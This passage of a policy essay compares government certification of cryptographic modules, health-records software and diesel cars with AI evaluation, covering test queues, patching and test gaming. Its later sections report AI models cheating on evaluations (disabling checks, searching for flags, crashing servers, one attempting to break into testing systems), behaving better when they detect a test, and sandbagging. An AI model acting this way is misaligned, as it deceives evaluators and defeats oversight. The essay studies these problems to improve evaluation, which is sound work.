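The card signed messages with a method called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number for each signature. Call this number k, the private key x, and the fingerprint of the message h. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and the card calculates the second one as

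s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod n

where n is a public constant and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, again ignoring multiples of n. An attacker can see r, s and h. If k also became known, the attacker could rearrange the equation and solve it for x:

x = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

The card worked through k one binary digit at a time, so a shorter k meant fewer steps and a faster signature. About one random k in 256 begins with at least eight zeros, and the card signed these slightly faster. Each fast signature gave the attacker a small clue about k and therefore about x. The researchers combined the clues from 2,100 signatures and recovered the whole key in about half an hour, with an ordinary card reader and a laptop.

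All of those signatures were valid, so comparing outputs could not have exposed the leak. Jančár and colleagues explain on their website that FIPS 140-2 did not require laboratories to test for it, even though the vendors' own security documents for these cards listed resistance to such attacks. The card's Common Criteria certificate left ECDSA out of its security requirements, so the flaw was outside its scope.

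The chip inside the card came with a secure version of the signing function and a fast one, and its certification documents warned that the fast version had no protection against such leaks and was unsuitable for secure data. The researchers suspected that the card's maker had used the fast version anyway, and the vendor confirmed it. Evaluators had described the chip accurately, but another company still built an insecure product with it.

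TPM-Fail was a similar timing leak in trusted platform modules, the security chips that help prove a computer's hardware and software are genuine. Its discoverers showed that an attacker could exploit it from another machine connected to the same network switch. Patel lists it with ROCA and Minerva among the critical flaws that researchers found in products certified at high levels.

The reason certification missed TPM-Fail is less clear. An algorithm test would have missed the leak because the signatures were correct, as with Minerva. But Common Criteria laboratories also search for vulnerabilities, so an evaluator could have measured the timing and noticed the pattern. The miss may therefore have been partly a failure of evaluation, though not necessarily a careless one, since attacks of this kind keep improving. Jančár and colleagues reanalysed the TPM-Fail data and cut the number of signatures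 needed from about 40,000 to 900. An evaluator who had judged the attack impractical because it needed so many signatures would soon have been wrong.

### Which AI properties could a server test in this way?

NIST's server works well where a public standard defines the right answer, a computer can check that answer, and new inputs are very easy to generate. Even then, passing shows only that a product conforms to the standard, which may itself be flawed. NIST once approved a random number generator, Dual EC, that it later withdrew.

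In AI evaluation, parts of the software around the model meet these conditions best. A harness should give the same answer the same score every time. A public server could send laboratories recorded model answers, some correct and some wrong in tricky ways, and compare the scores their harnesses produce. This would catch some of the silent failures that users reported in Inspect Evals. A server could also check that logs contain every required field. For sandboxes, it could try a list of forbidden network connections and confirm that each one fails, although this would not detect escape routes missing from the list.

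Hash functions can help establish which model was tested. If an evaluator records a hash of a model's weights, anyone with access to the weights in use can later check that they match. This would be a straightforward conformance test, and it would address a problem that also affects FIPS certificates, where buyers have to make sure that the version they install is the validated one.

Computers can also check the answers to tests of some model abilities. A server could generate new arithmetic problems, programming tasks or puzzles, so a developer would gain little from memorising old ones. The result would still be a score with no natural pass mark. For most dangerous capabilities, such as planning an attack on a realistic network, evaluators cannot generate good new tasks as easily. If they sent a developer the tasks and had it return the answers, as NIST does with vendors, they could not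 reuse those tasks.

Tendencies such as deception are more like the flaws that certification missed. A model that favours one company's products might give reasonable advice every time, and the bias would appear only across thousands of answers, much as ROCA appeared only across many keys. Evaluators can look for this if they keep full logs and analyse them together. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test is closer to the Minerva card, since the problem lies in how it produces its answers, which are themselves acceptable. To find that problem, evaluators may need the model's written reasoning or access to its internal workings, which a server that receives only final answers cannot provide.

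## Can official tests keep pace with what they test?

NIST's server can test a hash function the same way for decades, because the right answers never change. The rest of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) has to follow products that do change, and it has fallen behind in three ways. The standard ages while NIST works on a replacement. Modules wait in a queue for government review. Certified products tend to go unchanged, because changing them can invalidate the certificate.

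### The ageing standard

FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001. NIST announced in January 2005 that it would write a successor (*FIPS 140-3 Development*, NIST, 2017). It published drafts in 2007 and 2009, and the final version is dated 22 March 2019, 14 years after the announcement (NIST, 2019). The requirements were already old by then, since FIPS 140-3 relies on an international standard from 2012.

Replacing the old certificates took another seven and a half years. NIST began accepting modules for review under the new standard in 2022, and the last 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Under NIST's policy, agencies may keep those modules in existing systems but should not put them in new ones (NIST, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*). So for about 25 years, a vendor could sell the government new products certified under a standard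 written in 2001.

NIST limited the damage by keeping the list of approved algorithms in separate documents. It could therefore approve post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers, without rewriting FIPS 140-3. It also issues guidance on interpreting the standard, which helps an old text cover new products but can add requirements that vendors did not expect, as the Orange Book's interpretations did.

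### Two years in the queue

Work on the new standard also slowed reviews under the old one. During the transition, NIST warned vendors that the queue would keep growing, partly because the agency needed its limited staff to develop the new requirements.

Corsec, a company that helps vendors get certified, gives waiting times from an automated monitoring project in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In October 2023, the government's part of a FIPS 140-3 validation took 647 days. By May 2024 it took 728 days, compared with 393 days for modules under the old standard. Only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation when NIST announced an emergency measure in February 2024.

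The measure, called interim validation, was open to vendors that had submitted a 140-3 module before 1 January 2024. They could choose a lighter government review and receive a certificate valid for two years instead of five. atsec, an accredited laboratory, acknowledges in *Final call to submit for interim validation* that the lighter review gave customers less assurance. Corsec also warned that agencies might not accept the certificates.

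Laboratories disagreed about how much this helped. In late 2024 atsec described the queue as much improved. A year later Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the laboratory Lightship Security, said the measure had not significantly shortened the process. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people ran the program, with 236 modules in process. A typical Level 1 validation took about a year, of which testing took two to four months. A government shutdown that autumn caused further trouble because reviewers kept working while the staff who handled fees did not.

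Records for two modules show that they spent most of their time waiting for review to begin. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that archives NIST's lists, shows that an Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the list before final approval in June 2026. It waited for 329 of those days, and the review and exchange of comments took the other 48. An Intel module waited 250 days out of 341, according to sec-certs. Both totals are well below the 728-day figure, which supports atsec's view, though two modules are too few to establish an average. In both cases, more reviewers could have removed most of the delay without changing any test.

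Lawlor says NIST aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026, partly by giving some modules a narrower review. The list shrank quickly in the second half of 2026, from 295 modules on 28 June to 217 on 10 August, according to sec-certs, and to 181 on 30 November.

On that last date, NIST named 172 of the 181 modules. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start, nine of them for less than five weeks. The other four, all encrypted drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, possibly because of an unpaid fee. Another 69 modules were under review, and laboratories had to answer reviewers' comments on 52. NIST had therefore nearly eliminated the queue, a few months late.

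Certificates are still slow to arrive. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026, and Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, predicted approval before the end of the year. More than six months after the submission, NIST and the laboratory were still resolving comments. More work is coming, as NIST listed 226 modules at the laboratories on 28 November.

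Delays do the most harm when customers need something new. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added two post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 but did not receive a certificate covering them until November 2026, about 19 months later. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, points out that companies that build products on OpenSSL must then package and test the validated version themselves. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 public validation records in Hurst's database, the FIPS 140-3 Corpus, covered either algorithm. An agency could therefore face a deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography with no suitable product it was allowed to use.

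### Why a security patch can cost a vendor its certificate

Suppose a vendor certifies version 1.0 of a module and then finds a flaw that would let an attacker take control of it. The vendor fixes the flaw in version 1.1, which needs its own validation. Until that is complete, federal customers must choose between certified software with a known flaw and repaired software without a certificate.

The vendor can submit the repaired version for validation, and NIST has a separate type of submission for known vulnerabilities. Until the review is complete, though, customers cannot install the patch and keep their validated status. NIST acknowledges that this conflicts with the standard security advice to patch promptly. Even a patch to the surrounding operating system can cause problems, because it may change the environment in which the laboratory tested the module.

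Vendors freeze their code before testing, so a long queue makes it older still. If testing takes three months, the queue takes 728 days and the certificate lasts five years, an agency could buy a validated module whose code is more than seven years old.

The FIPS 140-3 Corpus gives some idea of how often vendors update certified products. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* reports that 324 of the 415 modules it examined (78%) had no recorded public update after their initial validation.

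Some of the 324 modules may not have needed a repair yet, because FIPS 140-3 certificates are fairly recent. Some vendors may also have released fixes without updating their certificates, in which case their customers may be running unvalidated code. A better measure of how much certification delays patches would compare how quickly vendors patch the certified and uncertified versions of the same product.

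In a comment on the essay, Peter Hesse argues that the rules make fixing a bug expensive for vendors and force them to wait a year or more, so it is cheaper to leave the bug alone. He suggests that NIST rerun its automated algorithm tests after every fix and publish how out of date each certificate is. This would give customers useful information, but Hurst argues that the flaws are usually in the code around the cryptography, which those tests do not cover.

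### Can NIST automate the review?

NIST has a project to automate more of the work on whole modules, as it already does for algorithms with ACVP. It began by sorting the evidence laboratories must supply. According to NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, a tester may need to read the vendor's documents, inspect source code, run the module or test its physical protection. The project turns evidence from the first three into structured data that a computer can check. It leaves out physical tests, such as trying to remove a tamper-resistant sticker without leaving a trace.

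Under the new process, a laboratory enters the type of module it is testing and the security level on NIST's server, which returns the requirements that apply. The laboratory then submits its evidence, all at once or in parts, and the server immediately flags missing or inconsistent entries. Previously, the laboratory might not have learned of such a mistake until a reviewer reached the submission. The server also builds the module's public security document from a standard template.

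People still make the final judgement. Celi and colleagues give the example of a laboratory submitting a network switch as a software module. Every field could be filled in, but a reviewer would still need to notice that the submission made no sense.

The project's reports have been slow to appear. The first status report covers work up to September 2024, but its final version is dated March 2026, according to Celi and colleagues. The second covers progress up to April 2025 and came out as a draft in September 2025. In it, Celi and colleagues still called the existing process "heavily manual", but they had added the instant checks and opened a demonstration server. According to a draft practice guide published in April 2026, validation had recently been taking up to two years, and NIST was adding the new tools to its live system during 2026.

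The guide's findings describe what the team built but give no figure for time saved. The queue shrank in the same year, but NIST had also planned narrower reviews for some modules. Without separate figures for each change, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from automation.

The tools also do little so far for vendors that need to release a patch, although NIST cites the patching dilemma as a reason for the project. The guide covers full submissions for new modules and leaves for a later phase those that only fix a known vulnerability.

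### What a similar delay would mean for AI

AI models improve much faster than cryptographic modules change. When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best score on the full set of questions was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools, which may explain some of the gain. The benchmark's makers have also released a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on it.

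A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Evaluators then need harder tasks. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's horizons are based on a 50% chance of success, while AISI's figures used 80%.

On METR's trend, the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. It would double about 6.6 times during a 728-day queue, growing roughly 100-fold. If the best models could complete one-hour tasks when a developer applied for a test, the best models two years later could complete 100-hour tasks, or two and a half weeks of full-time work.

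The table applies the same calculation to other delays in the cryptographic program.

| Delay | Length | Doublings at METR's rate | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and comments for the Amazon module | 48 days | 0.4 | 1.4 times |
| Amazon module's whole time on the list | 377 days | 3.4 | 11 times |
| OpenSSL's release to its certificate | 19 months | 5.3 | 39 times |
| 140-3 wait in May 2024 | 728 days | 6.6 | 100 times |

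These figures are illustrations, and the trend may not last two years. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, though the later figure comes from newer and harder tasks. That is a doubling every 4.2 months. Even at this slower rate, the horizon would grow about fiftyfold in 728 days. Abilities outside software may also improve at a different pace.

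At METR's rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. For a new test to still challenge the best models a year from now, it would need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Someone would have to design these tasks and pay experts to complete them to establish how long they take. This may be one reason METR finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

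### Which parts of an AI test age fastest?

Test items usually go out of date first. They can leak into training data, or they can become saturated, meaning models are good enough to solve them all. Keeping the items secret helps with leaks but doesn't prevent saturation, as happened with AISI's hardest cyber range.

Evaluators also need to review the range of difficulty regularly. If all the tasks are easy, strong models get nearly the same score. If all are very hard, weaker models score zero, and evaluators miss any progress models make before they can complete a task. A test with tasks that take from ten minutes to several weeks would stay useful for longer. It would also let evaluators replace the easiest tasks a few at a time while keeping enough old ones to compare new models with earlier ones.

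Token budgets go out of date almost as fast as test questions. A budget that seemed generous for last year's models may cut off this year's before they finish. A result can also go out of date even if the model has not changed, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

Other parts last longer. Logs will still have to include the model version, the settings and every action, even if the tasks are new. The formula for a confidence interval does not depend on which model is tested. Inspect's frequent releases show that a harness needs constant maintenance, but Inspect's three-part design has stayed useful through many generations of models.

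Sandboxes fall somewhere in between, because they must always keep code from reaching other systems, but this gets harder as models get better at hacking. A sandbox that contained last year's agents may have a weakness that a newer agent can find, so evaluators need to test it again before they run a much stronger model.

A government could reasonably expect to keep the logging, statistics and basic design of its harness for years. It should expect to keep replacing test items, and budget for that separately. Otherwise, maintaining the software could use up the money for new tasks, leaving the government with reliable software but tests that every leading model can pass.

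### What happens when a tested model changes?

AI developers could face the same conflict over patches as module vendors. Suppose an evaluator has approved a model, and the developer then learns that a certain prompt gets around the model's safeguards. The developer may retrain the model to fix this, but the evaluator has not tested the retrained version. If the law required a full evaluation before every change, the developer would have a reason to delay the fix.

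AI evaluators can rerun many tests automatically and at a manageable cost, which helps them keep pace with changes to AI systems. A regulator could therefore let developers release urgent fixes immediately, as long as they report the change and an evaluator reruns a standard set of tests soon afterwards. It could require a full evaluation for larger changes, such as a new model or a new set of tools.

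The hard part would be deciding what counts as a small change. Retraining can change behaviour it was not meant to affect, so a short description of the fix is weak evidence that the rest of the model is the same. Automatic tests would catch some of these effects, but only in the areas they cover.

### Should a law name a particular test?

When legal duties are tied to a benchmark score, the models they cover can change quickly. If a law passed in January 2025 had imposed extra safety duties on any model that scored above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, it would have covered no model at the time, but Claude Fable 5.2 would now be well above that threshold. The score is also a poor measure of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, which may be the lawmakers' real concern.

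The main argument for naming a test is certainty. Developers can prepare for a known test, and a regulator cannot easily change the requirements to favour one company. A law that required developers to pass whatever test the regulator preferred could bring back the shifting requirements of the Orange Book.

A better approach is to put the purpose in the law and the test in a document that is easier to revise. The law might cover models that can break into a realistic company network without human help, and have a public body choose the tests for that ability. The body would publish each version of the tests with start and expiry dates, as the organisers of the Ada program did. Developers would know which version applied to them, and the body would have a deadline for producing the next one.

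Test results should expire. FIPS certificates can last five years because the correct output of an encryption algorithm does not change. Evaluators might need to retest an AI system's capabilities after a few months, or whenever a better harness or a larger token budget becomes available.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the official test is late. NIST handled delays by issuing interim certificates that expired sooner and gave less assurance than full ones. A similar arrangement could work for an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can restrict or withdraw the model if a later test reveals a serious danger. It would be much riskier for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

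## Can developers game a government test?

Even an up-to-date test can give misleading results if a company prepares for the test instead of meeting the standard it is meant to check. The best-documented cases involve health records software and diesel cars, because lawsuits and criminal investigations exposed how the companies had passed.

### Sixteen drug codes

A 2009 US law offered doctors money to switch from paper to electronic health records. A doctor could earn up to $43,720 from Medicare or $63,750 from Medicaid, but only by using certified software. To get a certificate, a vendor had to declare that its product met the government's criteria and have an accredited private laboratory test it.

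One criterion required the software to label each electronic prescription with a code from RxNorm, a free national vocabulary with a separate code for every drug, formulation and dose. A pharmacy's computer could then identify exactly what the doctor had ordered.

eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, had not built this function, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in May 2017. The laboratory followed a script that set out every step of the test, including the 16 drugs it would ask for, and vendors could read the script beforehand. The company allegedly typed those 16 codes into the software it used for the test. It received its certificate in July 2013. In May 2015 the certification body tested the function again with the same script and the same 16 drugs, and the product passed again.

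For real prescriptions, the software used other drug codes, which sometimes did not match the drug's written description. The company later warned customers that a mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

The official tests exposed none of this. Brendan Delaney, a technician employed by New York City, noticed serious faults while installing the software for prisoners' healthcare at the Rikers Island jail. His lawyers, Phillips & Cohen (2017), list dosing errors and patient records that contained other patients' information. Delaney said senior city health officials were indifferent when he reported the problems. In May 2015 he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Federal lawyers investigated, took over the case and described how the company had passed its test.

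The company and three of its founders agreed to pay nearly all of a $155 million settlement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million. For five years, the company also had to pay an outside organisation to review its software quality, and to let customers move their data to a competitor for free.

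No court ruled on the allegations. In a letter to customers, eClinicalWorks (2017) admitted no wrongdoing and called the missing codes "completely inadvertent". It pointed out that RxNorm is free, that other parts of its product used the codes, and that most major pharmacies did not support them. These points make it less clear what the company stood to gain, but they do not explain why the software would have contained exactly the 16 codes in the script.

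Other vendors faced similar accusations. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims* describes allegations that Greenway Health modified the software it ran in the test to deceive its certifier. The department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* describes an auxiliary product that NextGen allegedly used only to perform the test scripts. Both companies settled without a finding of liability. By 2023 the federal prosecutor's office in Vermont had resolved five investigations of health records companies, which suggests that the weakness was in the certification program, not just in one vendor.

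### How many random queries would have caught it?

Suppose a product handles 90% of the codes in a large drug database. If a fixed, public list contains only codes from that 90%, the product passes every time. If the tester instead draws 16 codes at random, the product has a 90% chance of handling each one, and its chance of handling all 16 is

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185

or about 19%. With 29 random codes, its chance of passing falls below 5%, so the test catches it with 95% probability. In general, a product that lacks a share f of the database passes n random queries with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

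| Share of codes missing | Chance of passing 16 random queries | Queries needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | 5 |
| 10% | 19% | 29 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The RxNorm database was free, so a short program could have drawn new codes at random for each test. A product with only 16 of, say, 10,000 codes would almost certainly have failed on the first query.

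Random queries are much worse at finding small gaps, as the last two rows show. A tester can partly compensate by testing common or dangerous drugs more often, since a missing code for one of these would do more harm.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Regulators measure a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and the main American schedule covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes. Publishing the schedule makes results comparable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what to expect.

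Volkswagen struggled to make a diesel car that met the strict US limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to customers. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but creates more soot, which wears out a filter. In its US Department of Justice plea agreement, the company admitted that its engineers had instead written software to detect the official tests. The car met the limits during a test and reduced its emissions controls on the road.

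In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues figured out how the detection worked by studying the engine's software and technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. When the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software treated the drive as a possible test. It then tracked how far the car had travelled at each moment. Later versions compared this distance with up to seven pairs of curves, each pair marking the shortest and longest distances that would fit a particular test. Once the distance had fallen outside every pair, the software ruled out a test and changed how the engine ran.

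At the American test's average speed, for example, a car covers about three and a half miles in ten minutes, so a car that had gone ten miles in that time could not be following the test's schedule. The software could safely classify an ordinary drive as a test, since the car would only run more cleanly than necessary, but it had to avoid classifying a test as an ordinary drive.

Contag and colleagues also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned one of its emissions filters less often after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test of the time lasted just under 20 minutes. Regulators had known about such tricks for decades. In the early 1990s, some Cadillacs polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and official tests ran with it off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine, but the test schedules remained public and predictable.

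### What road tests found

In 2014 Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, a study for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests on a dynamometer. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty measuring equipment was an unlikely explanation.

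California's regulator pursued the discrepancy, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The company later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*. The Congressional Research Service says the software was reportedly in 11 million cars worldwide.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told carmakers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. In 2017 the European Union began requiring new models to pass a test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. At first, the EU let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for measurement error.

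The British, German and French governments also tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Their emissions averaged more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers argued that legal exemptions covered the software responsible, which they had not hidden. A government that finds a gap between laboratory and road results can therefore still face a long argument over whether anyone broke the rules.

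### Contamination: when a model has seen the answers

Each of these tricks resembles a problem in AI evaluation. The 16 drug codes are most like contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. A developer can cause it by accident, since models learn from vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs that models had memorised SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark that asks models to fix real faults in open-source software. The researchers gave models a description of each fault but no code, and asked which file needed repair. Models named the right file in up to 76% of the benchmark's tasks, but in at most 53% of tasks from projects outside it. The gap suggests memorisation, though not necessarily of the answers, because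 the benchmark uses well-known projects and models may have learned how the projects' files are organised from other sources.

Fresh test items can expose contamination, but an evaluator needs more of them than it would to catch a missing drug code. One error is enough to show that an RxNorm product is faulty, whereas even an uncontaminated AI model gets many items wrong. Suppose a model scores 60% on 100 public tasks and 50% on 100 new ones. The margin of error on the difference is again about 14 points, so chance could explain the gap. The evaluator would need about 190 tasks in each set to reduce the margin to 10 points, and would also have to show that the new tasks were no harder than the old.

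### Selective submission: choosing which model takes the test

AI developers can game a test in milder ways than NextGen allegedly did with its test-only product. They can test many versions of a model and publish the best result, or submit a version that differs from the one customers get.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It analyzed records of about two million comparisons and found that a few companies could test versions of their models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

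Picking the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions each have a 40% chance of solving any task, and each takes a different random set of 100 tasks. The best of the 27 would score about 50% on average. A reader who saw only that score would overestimate the model by about 10 points.

The published score can also come from a different version of the model than the one released. Meta disclosed at launch that its entry near the top of the rankings was an experimental version tuned for conversation. TechCrunch reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025) that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

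A government that runs its own tests can prevent much of this by recording every attempt and checking that the released model is the one it tested. But if it sees only the versions a developer chooses to submit, it cannot tell how many versions the developer first tried on similar tests.

### Models that exploit the scoring

Health records vendors could also benefit from errors in how the government's measures were calculated. According to the Justice Department, Greenway knew that an earlier product miscalculated how often doctors gave patients a summary of their visit, but left the error in place so that its customers would still receive their payments. AI models can exploit scoring errors without any help from the developer.

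Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes what CAISI found in December 2025 when it used an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests. The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs where cheating produced a success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
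| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Switched off the checks in the code that would have failed | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server with a flood of traffic or similar attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are minimums, since the search may have missed some cases. The first three would barely change a score. The last is about as large as the standard error on a 100-task test, so it could change which of two models appears better.

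In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on models' attempts to cheat in capture-the-flag tests with set rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, which gives higher rates than counting only successes. An AI monitor read each model's actions and any available reasoning, and staff checked the monitor against examples they had identified by hand. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the lowest rate was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

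More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. But a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats. In one test, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing code and running it on an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI said it could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

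Asking the models about their behaviour did not reliably reveal cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's software reduced a car's emissions when it detected a test. An AI model may also behave better when it detects a test. Even with unfamiliar questions, it may recognize the test from an artificial-looking company, a suspiciously convenient password or a familiar exam format.

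Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which were tests. If you picked one test and one real example at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Both models and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of ordinary chat.

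Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that it can. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were in a test and more if they did not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

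New questions do little to solve this problem, because the model may respond to the general style of a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by basing them on real tasks and using working software instead of crude imitations. They can also check whether a model's behaviour changes when they remove clues that it is being tested. Both approaches become harder as models get better at noticing small details.

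### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

Volkswagen's managers chose to cheat. According to the company's plea agreement, engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. Prosecutors could follow those decisions through emails and meetings.

An AI model may learn to act differently in tests without anyone planning it. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which can include successful cheating. The developer may not know this has happened, and may be as keen as the government to find out. AISI therefore uses the word "cheating" without assuming that a model intends to deceive.

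Finding the cause is also harder in an AI model than in engine software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that examined 926 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in 406 of them. This worked because the software contained identifiable curves and switches. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand, and researchers cannot yet reliably search them for a rule such as "behave well during tests".

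A developer might also prefer a low score on a test of dangerous skills, because a high score could delay a release. A model might also deliberately underperform without the developer's involvement. Both are called sandbagging, and random items do not prevent it, since a model can fail new questions as easily as old ones. In an AISI exercise, one team trained some models to underperform, and another tried ten ways of detecting them but could not do so reliably. Further training on a correct answer brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which could lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that they were.

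### Which defences need the state?

| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied test items | Memorised answers | Models can recognise the style of a test | Good software and people to write items |
| Transcript review | Exploiting the scoring | Some cheating leaves few traces | Good software and access to full logs |
| Testing after release | Special versions for the test | Real use is hard to observe | Ordinary customer access, or legal powers to see internal records |
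| Penalties | Deliberate deception | Nobody may have planned the behaviour | State powers |
| Whistleblower rewards | Deception that staff or customers notice | Few outsiders see how developers train models | State powers |

Varying the items takes little work for drug codes but a lot for realistic hacking or biology tasks, so evaluators usually want to reuse those tasks and need to keep them secret.

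Reading a few transcripts is not enough to find rare cheating. If 14% of transcripts contain an attempt to cheat, an evaluator who reads 20 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 0.3%, the evaluator would need to read about 1,000 for the same chance. NIST therefore recommends AI tools that can search all the logs, and AISI also has staff check transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. Hamin and Edelman say evaluators should also close loopholes in advance and state the rules clearly, such as whether a model may use the internet.

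Evaluation software cannot search a model's reasoning if the developer withholds it. AISI, for example, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. A government can negotiate for this access, as CAISI has done for unreleased models, but only a law can compel a developer that refuses.

Evaluators need the least power to test a product after release when anyone can buy it. The West Virginia researchers did not need a carmaker's permission to measure its exhaust, and an evaluator can test a public AI model through an ordinary account. The test after release must differ from the earlier one, though, or it will repeat the mistake in the eClinicalWorks retest. Checking how a model behaves with real customers is harder, because their conversations are private and the developer holds the records. Outsiders have no access to models that a developer uses only inside the company.

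Penalties work only if companies expect to be caught and the penalty exceeds the gain. General Motors' $11 million fine did not stop Volkswagen from trying something similar a decade later. Proving intent would be especially hard with AI, but the False Claims Act offers a useful example. It covers companies that make false claims knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A similar rule for AI could punish developers that vouch for a model's behaviour while ignoring clear signs that it acts differently in tests, without punishing those that looked carefully, found nothing and reported their methods honestly.

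Whistleblower rewards helped in the health records cases because people outside the vendors could see the faults. Delaney worked for a customer, and so did the two health professionals who shared $5.58 million in the NextGen case. Each customer of an AI developer sees only a small part of how a model behaves, and only the developer's staff may know which versions it tested or what it trained them on. Engineers at Volkswagen complained to their managers, but the cheating continued for years.

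The False Claims Act would also miss many AI cases, because it applies to false claims for government money. It could cover a developer that lied about test results to win a federal contract, but probably not one that gamed a voluntary safety test with no payment attached. To encourage AI company staff to report such gaming, lawmakers would need to create a separate reward and protect whistleblowers from being fired.

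## Should the tests be public or secret?

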